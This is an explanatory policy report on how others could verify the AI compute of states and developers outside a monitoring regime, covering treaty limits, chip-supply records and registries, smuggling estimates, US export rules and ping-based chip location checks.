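# Verifying compute use by AI developers outside a monitoring regime

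## Who would be outside a compute-monitoring regime?

A compute-monitoring regime is a set of rules under which states or companies declare the computing power they use for artificial intelligence (AI) and let someone else check those declarations. "Compute" means both this computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Most proposals for such regimes start with parties that have agreed to be checked. A state or developer that has not agreed is a non-participant, and how much others can find out about it depends on whether its own government or the companies that sell it chips will help.

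No binding international regime for monitoring compute exists. Governments rely on national laws, export controls, and voluntary commitments. Some of the laws require developers to report on themselves, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The commitments include the White House Accord, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents, but experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect it to lead to talks on comprehensive AI governance. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, speaking in November of incident warnings and an exchange of testing practices, neither of which involves counting chips.

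### Why the rules attach to compute

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are public anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict one encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed. Chips are harder to spread. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in very large buildings. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain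 is narrow. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

A monitoring regime would use compute as a proxy for dangerous AI. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a direct ban on dangerous AI is not feasible while the dangers are so poorly understood, but it is feasible to check that nobody is using a given set of chips for a large training run. Compute too small to support such a run is excluded from the outset, which spares owners of home computers and makes verification cheaper. However, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that small specialised models, including some for military use, could pose major risks that rules on large-scale compute would miss.

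Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes. Because chips differ in speed, they measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100 chip, about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies, either to a training run (in FLOP) or to a cluster of chips (in H100-equivalents). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed (an assumption for this example), 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach that threshold in about 29 days, while 16 H100s would need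 about five years.

### Four ways to be outside

States that never joined would be outside the regime. Under treaty law, a state is a party only if it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it, so a government that helped draft the text but did not ratify it is also outside. Such a state would not have to submit declarations or accept inspection visits. It could matter even without an AI industry of its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists the participation of every state that hosts large-scale compute among the broader challenges for verification, because a host could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a party that has signed.

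A developer may be based in a state outside the regime. It may never have refused monitoring, because nobody was in a position to ask for it. Its government could regulate it but has made no commitment to other states to do so. The developer's chips may be in a different country, though. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to get round checks that depend on location. A developer from a participating state could therefore avoid the regime by renting chips in an outside state. If a developer from an outside state rents chips in a participating one, it comes within reach of the host's law.

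A developer may also decline to join a voluntary scheme in a state that does take part. Declining breaks no rule, but the government can make participation mandatory by law if domestic politics allows. Baker and colleagues assume governments can do this when they describe a government constraining private companies on its territory as part of an agreement.

A participant that cheats in secret differs from all of these because it has signed the agreement and filed declarations, but hidden something. Many of the tools for catching it, such as satellite images, customs and payment records, power consumption, informants and intelligence, also work on a non-participant, but the evidence can prove different things in the two cases. Baker and colleagues split verification into two jobs: checking that declared uses of compute are accurate and within the rules, and checking that nothing is undeclared,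 whether a hidden use of a known cluster or a hidden cluster. Both jobs have a starting point when a participant cheats, because an inspector can compare its declarations with its chips, logs and electricity use. If the participant turns the inspector away, others could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and an agreement could define the refusal itself as a breach.

A non-participant has filed no declaration that evidence could contradict, and it has the right to refuse inspectors. Of the methods used on participants, only the search for clusters still applies, and finding one does not prove a breach, because the owner never promised not to build it. The owner may not even hide the site. Scher and colleagues also treat countries outside an agreement and covert state-backed projects in member countries as separate threats. They direct their nonproliferation measures,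 beginning with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly at non-members.

### Why one capable outsider can matter

An actor outside the regime may itself create the danger. Baker and colleagues give the example of an insecure AI system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that takes care over its own systems is still exposed to the risks from everyone else's, and its caution may have weakened its own industry. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that companies are also exposed, because an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl or Three Mile Island could jeopardize their future wherever it happened and whoever caused it.

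Fear of an outsider can do damage before the outsider has built anything, because states that cannot tell whether a rival is holding back have a reason not to hold back themselves. Baker and colleagues already see this in domestic politics. Technology lobbyists told the US Congress that strict safety rules would let China overtake the United States, and the Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greater threat. This suggests that the worry influences legislators even without proof that the rival is racing. But these countries had no agreement between them, so the evidence cannot show how a large coalition would react to one holdout.

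In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country, but this applies only if the aim is a halt. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep a fixed level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They suggest using verification for the more modest purpose of overseeing the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new capabilities and can use them for defence before they spread. A regime with that purpose can tolerate an outsider two years behind the leading developers, but not one level with them.

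The list of outsiders that matter would also change as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, the number of operations would fall by a factor of 81, and a result that now takes 1,000 chips for a month would take about a dozen chips for the same time. A state with a few hundred chips would matter little when the regime began, but four years later it would be well within the range of capability that the rules were written to cover.

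### What a treaty leaves open

The participants cannot bind an outside state just by naming it in the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights "for a third State without its consent". Under Article 35, a provision creates an obligation for a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. The scholarly commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* derives the Article 34 rule from the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute.

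Private developers are not parties to treaties between states, so a treaty applies to them indirectly, through the laws of governments that have joined it.

Several routes remain, and none requires the outsider to accept the treaty. The developer's own government may regulate it for reasons of its own. Suppliers may decline to sell, and because so few companies can make advanced chips, refusals by a handful would hurt the developer. Sellers and cloud companies may also attach conditions to what they provide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one such arrangement, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check the notification before granting access to large-scale compute. A developer from an outside state would have to accept such terms as a condition of purchase. Finally, other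 states can monitor the developer from outside.

The routes through suppliers and through conditions work only on those who buy chips. A state that makes its own chips, or gets by with older ones it already has, can ignore both routes.

### Which methods work without consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting violations by whose cooperation each one needs. It calls the five that need no access "national technical means", an arms-control term that normally refers to a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. Three are inspections that need the suspected state's permission. Two depend on features inside the chips, so they need hardware makers' cooperation. The first two columns of the table below follow this division, and the third is an inference from it.

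| Method | Cooperation it needs | If the suspected state has not consented |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing by satellite or aircraft | None | Available |
| Whistleblowers | None | Available, if insiders can get word out |
| Energy monitoring | None | Available through grid data that intelligence services obtain |
| Customs data analysis | None | Available for chips that cross a cooperating border |
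| Financial intelligence | None | Available for payments through cooperating banks |
| Data-centre inspections | Suspected state | Lost |
| Inspections of AI developers | Suspected state | Lost |
| Inspections of chip factories | Suspected state | Lost at home, available at foreign suppliers |
| Chip location tracking | Hardware makers | Possible for new chips from cooperating makers |
| Chip-based reporting of forbidden uses | Hardware makers | Possible for new chips from cooperating makers |

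Wasil and colleagues group visits to chip factories with the other inspections, which makes sense if the suspect manufactures its own chips. But most states do not make advanced chips. If a non-participant imports them, inspectors need permission from the country where the factory is, and that country may well be in the regime.

Methods built into the chip have a similar advantage. The manufacturer cooperates before the chip has an owner, so a non-participant that bought new chips abroad would get the mechanism with them. But Wasil and colleagues expect evaders to modify firmware or fake a chip's location, and they point out that the advanced chips already in circulation lack these mechanisms. Experts also disagree about whether hardware-based verification is feasible. The estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total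 impossibility.

Even the five methods that need no access work less well against a state that has made no commitments. Satellites can photograph any country, but Wasil and colleagues note that the images would be more useful if states agreed not to interfere with observation, as the parties to the START nuclear treaties did. A non-participant has not agreed to this and may put its data centre underground or pump the heat into a lake.

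The biggest loss is knowledge of what a non-participant's chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts; the owner would have to monitor its machines and report. Wasil and colleagues think an observer with a reasonably accurate figure for a site's energy use could roughly estimate the number of operations, well enough to expose a large violation. But a total for the site does not distinguish one huge training run from thousands of small jobs. Other states can therefore partly check a limit on the size of a non-participant's clusters, but can hardly check a limit on its training runs. Baker and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from a different list of methods. Of the six layers of verification they describe, they mark only national intelligence as possibly feasible for a state acting alone, and they call its effectiveness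 unclear.

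## What do chip production and sales records reveal?

Unless a non-participant makes its own chips, foreign companies already have records of manufacturing them, building them into servers and selling them. Chip accounting combines these records to estimate how much compute a non-participant could have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, none of which has to be very large.

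### From the lithography machine to the buyer

A lithography machine uses light to print the circuits of an AI chip on a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML's machines provide. TSMC's fabrication plants, or fabs, turn most of these wafers into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A packaging plant then mounts each die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the die busy. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as makers of this memory. TSMC also dominates the packaging process, known as CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield.

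More companies become involved after a chip is packaged. *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites Jacob Feldgoise, of the research centre CSET, as saying that chip designers often do not sell to the end user. A chip may first go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. The table below lists the records that a regime could ask for at each step. Companies already keep many of these records for their own business, but no international body collects them.

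| Step | Main companies | Record they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Serial number, buyer and site of each EUV machine |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Wafers started, working dies per wafer, customer for each batch |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM stacks shipped to each packaging plant |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, each with its own identity number |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell and others | Which chips went into which server |
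| Sale and export | Distributors, resellers, cloud companies | Invoice, customs entry, export licence, delivery address |

An inspector could check the early records against one another. Suppose a chip model takes eight stacks of memory, and the memory makers report sending eight million stacks to the packaging plant. The plant can have made at most a million chips of that model. If it reports 900,000, the other 800,000 stacks must be in storage, in scrap or in unreported chips. In practice the inspector would have to count several models together, because Nvidia's older Hopper chips and newer Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, fab capacity and packaging, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

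### Joining the records in a registry

A chip registry is a record of each chip's identity, owner and declared location. The packaging plant would open an entry when it numbers the chip, and each seller would then add the next holder. Only suppliers fill in the entry up to the final sale, so the final user does not have to agree to anything. For a chip that goes to a non-participant, the entry would end with whatever name and address the last cooperating seller had for the buyer.

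Koopmanschap and Barten want a stricter system, which would track every new AI chip from the fab to its installation in a monitored facility and refuse transfers outside the regime by default. If that worked, governments would have to search only for chips made before tracking began. Tracking should also keep working as the amount of compute that matters falls. A data centre with 100 chips is much harder to spot from outside than one with 10,000, but cluster size makes little difference to a registry that tracks each chip individually.

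False customer names are a bigger problem. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC could have counted those chips correctly and still recorded the wrong customer. Smugglers can also forge serial numbers. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who had already sent servers to China. When they heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers onto other servers. A secret key inside each chip would be harder to copy than a label, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests pairing a central registry with timed signals that test roughly where a chip is.

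### Working out what could be hidden

The accounting itself is a subtraction:

chips produced − chips traced to known owners − chips verified as destroyed = the most that could be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from the research institute Epoch AI. It estimates that companies had produced 20.2 million chips, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The public data contain no figure for verified destruction, so Koopmanschap and Barten set that term to zero, which leaves about 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced, and they treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

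These figures are in H100-equivalents, although the units are called chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a correction of about a million H100-equivalents as around 5 per cent of the total, which puts the total near 20 million. The Chinese figure is also consistent with this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists about 2 million Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese customers bought legally, and 1.25 million made by Huawei. Many of these more than 3 million physical chips are slow, so together they come to only about 1.16 million H100-equivalents.

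For anyone looking for the missing chips, the number to find depends on the model. A million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s or nearly seven million H20s, the weak model that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips by their speed at 8-bit precision where they support it, so its totals will not exactly match a count made at 16 bits.

A 1 per cent error in the total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, that many H100s would reach the proposed training limit of 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours. A balance that is 99 per cent accurate could therefore still miss a cluster far above the threshold.

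Public figures for chip sales are less than 99 per cent accurate. Epoch AI mostly infers Nvidia's output by dividing revenue by estimated prices, according to its *Methodology* for chip sales. The result for October 2025 was 2.54 million Blackwell chips, whereas a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, implied 3 million. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the difference is more than a million H100-equivalents, though it is partly offset because the model gave 300,000 more Hopper chips than Huang did. Epoch AI also forgot to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which added about a million H100-equivalents that did not exist. An observer could have mistaken these for a hidden cluster of the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten think possible.

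A working registry ought to be more accurate, because serial numbers would remove the guesswork about prices. However, chips take time to get from the seller to a working data centre. Epoch AI estimates that if deployment lags sales by two quarters, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The other 8 million or so would have been in transit, in assembly or waiting for a building. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so the same percentage error covers more compute each year.

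### What it means to know the owner

Epoch AI estimated who owns 15.7 million H100-equivalents without tracing individual chips. Its *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It then divides this revenue among companies using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' spending. The estimates are good enough to identify the large owners. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the compute it tracked at the end of 2025.

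The owners Epoch AI cannot name are probably mostly ordinary businesses. It expects that dozens of smaller cloud companies own much of the remaining Nvidia compute, some of it in government-supported projects in countries such as Canada, France and the Netherlands. Tesla reported having 120,000 H100-equivalents, but the charts still include it under "Other" because it is small. A missing name therefore usually means that nobody published one, and the 3.36 million is not evidence of hidden clusters.

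Knowing who owns chips does not establish where they are or who uses them. Epoch AI's ownership data do not include location, and a company based in one country often builds data centres in another. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and the ownership data attribute the compute they rent to the cloud companies that supply it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates developers' use separately.

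This weakens the claim that the subtraction gives an upper bound. Subtracting every chip with a known owner assumes that no known owner has a hidden site. Companies in participating states would have to allow inspections to prove this, and if a whole state stays outside, the assumption is useless. Everyone may agree that a chip belongs to a Chinese company without knowing which building it is in.

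For a state like that, an observer would do better to add up its sources of supply, as ChinaTalk did in 2026. It estimated that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country: 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from its own manufacturers. Chinese companies could rent perhaps another million abroad, for a total of 2.8 million and a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China's AI models need and arrived at nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

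### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She does not name its source, but the number fits the median of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In H100-equivalents, the median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's compute.

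Epoch AI reached this figure by two routes. The first started with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and journalism covering about 157,000 chips, then lowered that number to account for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the total, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It could not rule out rates from 10 to 80 per cent, a range that alone changes the estimate by a factor of eight.

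For the second method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers inside China (between 38 and 150 for 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Averaging the simulated results pushed the combined median towards the higher figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very large values.

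The main public estimates are as follows, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, covered only 2024.

| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
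| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. The CNAS evidence was thin. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and warned that the sellers' claims about their stock were probably unreliable. It seems safe to say that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but the evidence supports little beyond that.

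One prosecution accounts for about half of the alleged chips on Epoch AI's list. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over servers worth about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged sales to a front company, and that brokers then moved the servers to China. On Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege the arrival of only $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. But they also say that the front company could not have stored or used everything it bought, and that most of it went on to China. Courts have yet to test most of the cases on the list. After this case became public, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

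Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a closer example of chip accounting. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. Finding the gap also required an on-site count, because import records alone would have shown only that Megaspeed was a large customer.

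### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Smuggling chips into China is an offence largely because the United States claims authority, through its foreign direct product rule, over chips that may never enter its territory. Under this rule, a product made abroad can need a US export licence if its manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it relies on major equipment derived from such technology. The rule applies to particular products, destinations and buyers. The Commerce Department introduced a version for advanced computing chips bound for China in October 2022, and extended it to more countries a year later. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and TSMC makes them with the help of American equipment, so a reseller in Malaysia may need a US licence to send one to Shanghai.

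The rule works without the consent of the buyer's government, so it is useful against a non-participant. It places the duty on sellers and can produce licences, end-user statements and shipping records from which a registry could start. However, it gives American officials no right to enter a foreign warehouse, and selling a restricted chip inside China is not illegal. Feldgoise points out that manufacture abroad makes diversion much harder for US law enforcement to detect. The enforcing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and some overseas checks.

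The US government can also loosen the rules. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) sets out the conditions. Exports may not materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American users, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments for use in the United States. The seller must document who will use the chips, including remote users. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff.

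Tang and Tran cite an estimate that these rules would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so this would nearly double the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China. Nvidia had not begun shipping them by the end of its financial quarter in January 2026. Beijing has reportedly made some of its own approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips as well. Licensed sales are easier to account for than smuggled chips because they leave a record of the buyer and quantity, but Tang and Tran expect the license conditions to be hard to audit once the chips are in China.

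### Chips that a registry would miss

A new registry would start with no entries for chips already in use. Participants could declare these chips and let inspectors count them, but only estimates would be available for a non-participant's older chips. Epoch AI's data go back only to 2022, though it thinks they capture most of the stock because chips probably last three to six years. If the world's total compute grew as fast as sales have, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would make up only about 16 per cent of it two years later. Old chips could remain useful for longer than that share suggests, however, as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result.

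The other gap is chips that a state designs and makes for itself. A state outside the regime can run a fab openly and decline to disclose its output. The gap therefore remains even if, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, nobody can yet build a secret fab capable of making frontier AI chips because such plants are too large and complex.

China is the obvious case. Epoch AI cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024. ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that Chinese customers had acquired about 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Alibaba's chip company T-Head had sold about 470,000 chips, Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000, all much slower than Huawei's. The total for all Chinese makers was 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Tang and Tran say that the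 million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026, which implies an expected output of fewer than 500,000.

Some of these chips are less independent of foreign suppliers than they appear. If the allegation about front companies is correct, some Huawei products may contain silicon from TSMC, and better checks on TSMC's customers would have reduced the Chinese total. It is also uncertain whether Chinese chips perform to their specifications.

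ChinaTalk is more confident in its figure for domestic production than in its figures for smuggling or rented compute, because many of the production numbers come from company reports. Several of the manufacturers plan to go public and will then have to publish more. A non-participant's companies disclose this information for commercial reasons, but their government could tell them to stop.

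## Can a chip's location be checked after it is sold?

A chip registry shows only the last address that a cooperating seller recorded. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of IFP points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China on paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. A registry based on those papers would have placed the servers in the wrong countries. Location verification checks where a chip actually is, either by timing signals to it or by visiting the site.

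### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a secret key inside the chip and a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server. One check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number, known as the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
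3. The server stops the clock and confirms, with a matching public key, that the signature came from that particular chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The message had to go out and come back, so the conversion is:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip 2 milliseconds after sending a request, the signals covered at most 600 km in total, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

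A smuggler could put a computer in Singapore to answer for the chip, but without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The chip also couldn't sign in advance, because the server picks a new random number for each challenge.

A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server and can confirm, for example, that it is in Singapore. A slow reply to one server proves very little and cannot show that the chip is in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the formula allows any distance up to 4,500 km, so the chip might be in Shenzhen or across the street on a congested network.

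Some delay is unavoidable, because light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and the chip needs time to sign. The server cannot safely subtract either delay, because a smuggler might have a radio link or a faster way of signing. If signing took 10 milliseconds, the server could show only that a chip in the next room was within 1,500 km. That would be enough to rule out China from a server in Singapore, which is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A server in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply in less than a millisecond. Using more servers helps, since the chip must be within range of every server that gets a reply, but they have to be close to the chip.

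### Comparing pings with other methods

GPS, the obvious alternative, does not suit data centres because its signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In its 2024 report, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) acknowledged that timed signals are much less precise than GPS but considered them precise enough to enforce export controls, which only require knowing which country a chip is in.

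*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed five kinds of method for checking a chip's location. Feldgoise described the study in his interview with Tavenner. The methods were physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and "topology-based" methods, which infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

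Network connections are a weak way to check a chip's location. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, within the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava spotted them through a monitoring tool that outsiders can often reach, sometimes without a password. This kind of search is attractive for checking on those outside a monitoring regime because it doesn't require anyone's consent. But Lava could not establish where the chips physically were, and the owner could have hidden them by blocking outside access to the tool.

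The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare their two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise sees the inspections mainly as a way to follow up.

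Pings would be cheaper than inspections because most of their cost is for servers and software, which can serve many chips, whereas every inspection requires people to travel to a site. A result that holds in 10 million scenarios is less likely to depend on one favorable assumption, but all the scenarios came from one model. No government has yet run a ping system at this scale.

Published estimates of the cost of pings vary. IAPS thought that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate that a global system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower estimate therefore cannot include a full network of dedicated servers, and Transformer interprets it as the cost of the firmware update. Renting servers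 could lower the cost, and a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's cloud. The highest annual estimate, $12.5 million, is half a per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment.

The two institutes agree that timed signals are the most promising method, but CSET differs in recommending changes to the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) summarises CSET's reasoning. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest option but the least secure. Signing in specially designed hardware is the most secure, but it cannot be added to chips that customers already have. Firmware is a compromise, because the manufacturer can update it on existing chips.

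### When a chip does not answer

Every version of the method depends on the chip replying. A chip cannot reply if it is in a warehouse or a crate, or if its owner has switched it off. If exported chips take as long to reach a working data centre as Epoch AI assumes, many would fail to reply for innocent reasons.

Some working chips would not respond to location checks either. Operators may keep sensitive data centres off the internet. Owners of older chips can decline the update, and some chips under export control lack the secure area that protects the signing key. When Nvidia developed its own location software in late 2025, it planned to start with its newest generation, Blackwell, and was still exploring support for the previous two, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

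A chip's failure to respond is therefore weak evidence that it was smuggled. Suppose that, of a million exported chips with the feature, 10,000 don't respond because they were smuggled and 50,000 don't respond because of storage, repairs or network faults. Only one in six of the chips that don't respond would be smuggled. An investigator would do better to look for patterns among them. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that some illegal shipments contain 10,000 chips and go straight into a data centre. If no chip in a shipment of that size ever responds from its declared address, an investigator has a much better reason to send an inspector than if 10,000 scattered chips don't respond.

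Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. An ordinary computer in Singapore could then sign the server's challenges while the chip ran in Shenzhen, and the server would record a fast and apparently genuine reply. Tee and Happel suggest identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

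The method still has some value even if keys can be stolen. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys. Feldgoise argues that location checks would help enforcement partly by forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion, though he thinks nobody can know how many smugglers this would deter.

### Tracking that already happens

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge of the practice, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The shipments included products from Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD.

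These trackers need no consent from the buyer or the importing country's government, and they work on chips that have no location feature. But they follow a package rather than the chips themselves, and anyone who finds one while unpacking a server can remove it. They are suited to exposing a smuggling route and collecting evidence for a prosecution, but they could not keep track of a country's chips over several years.

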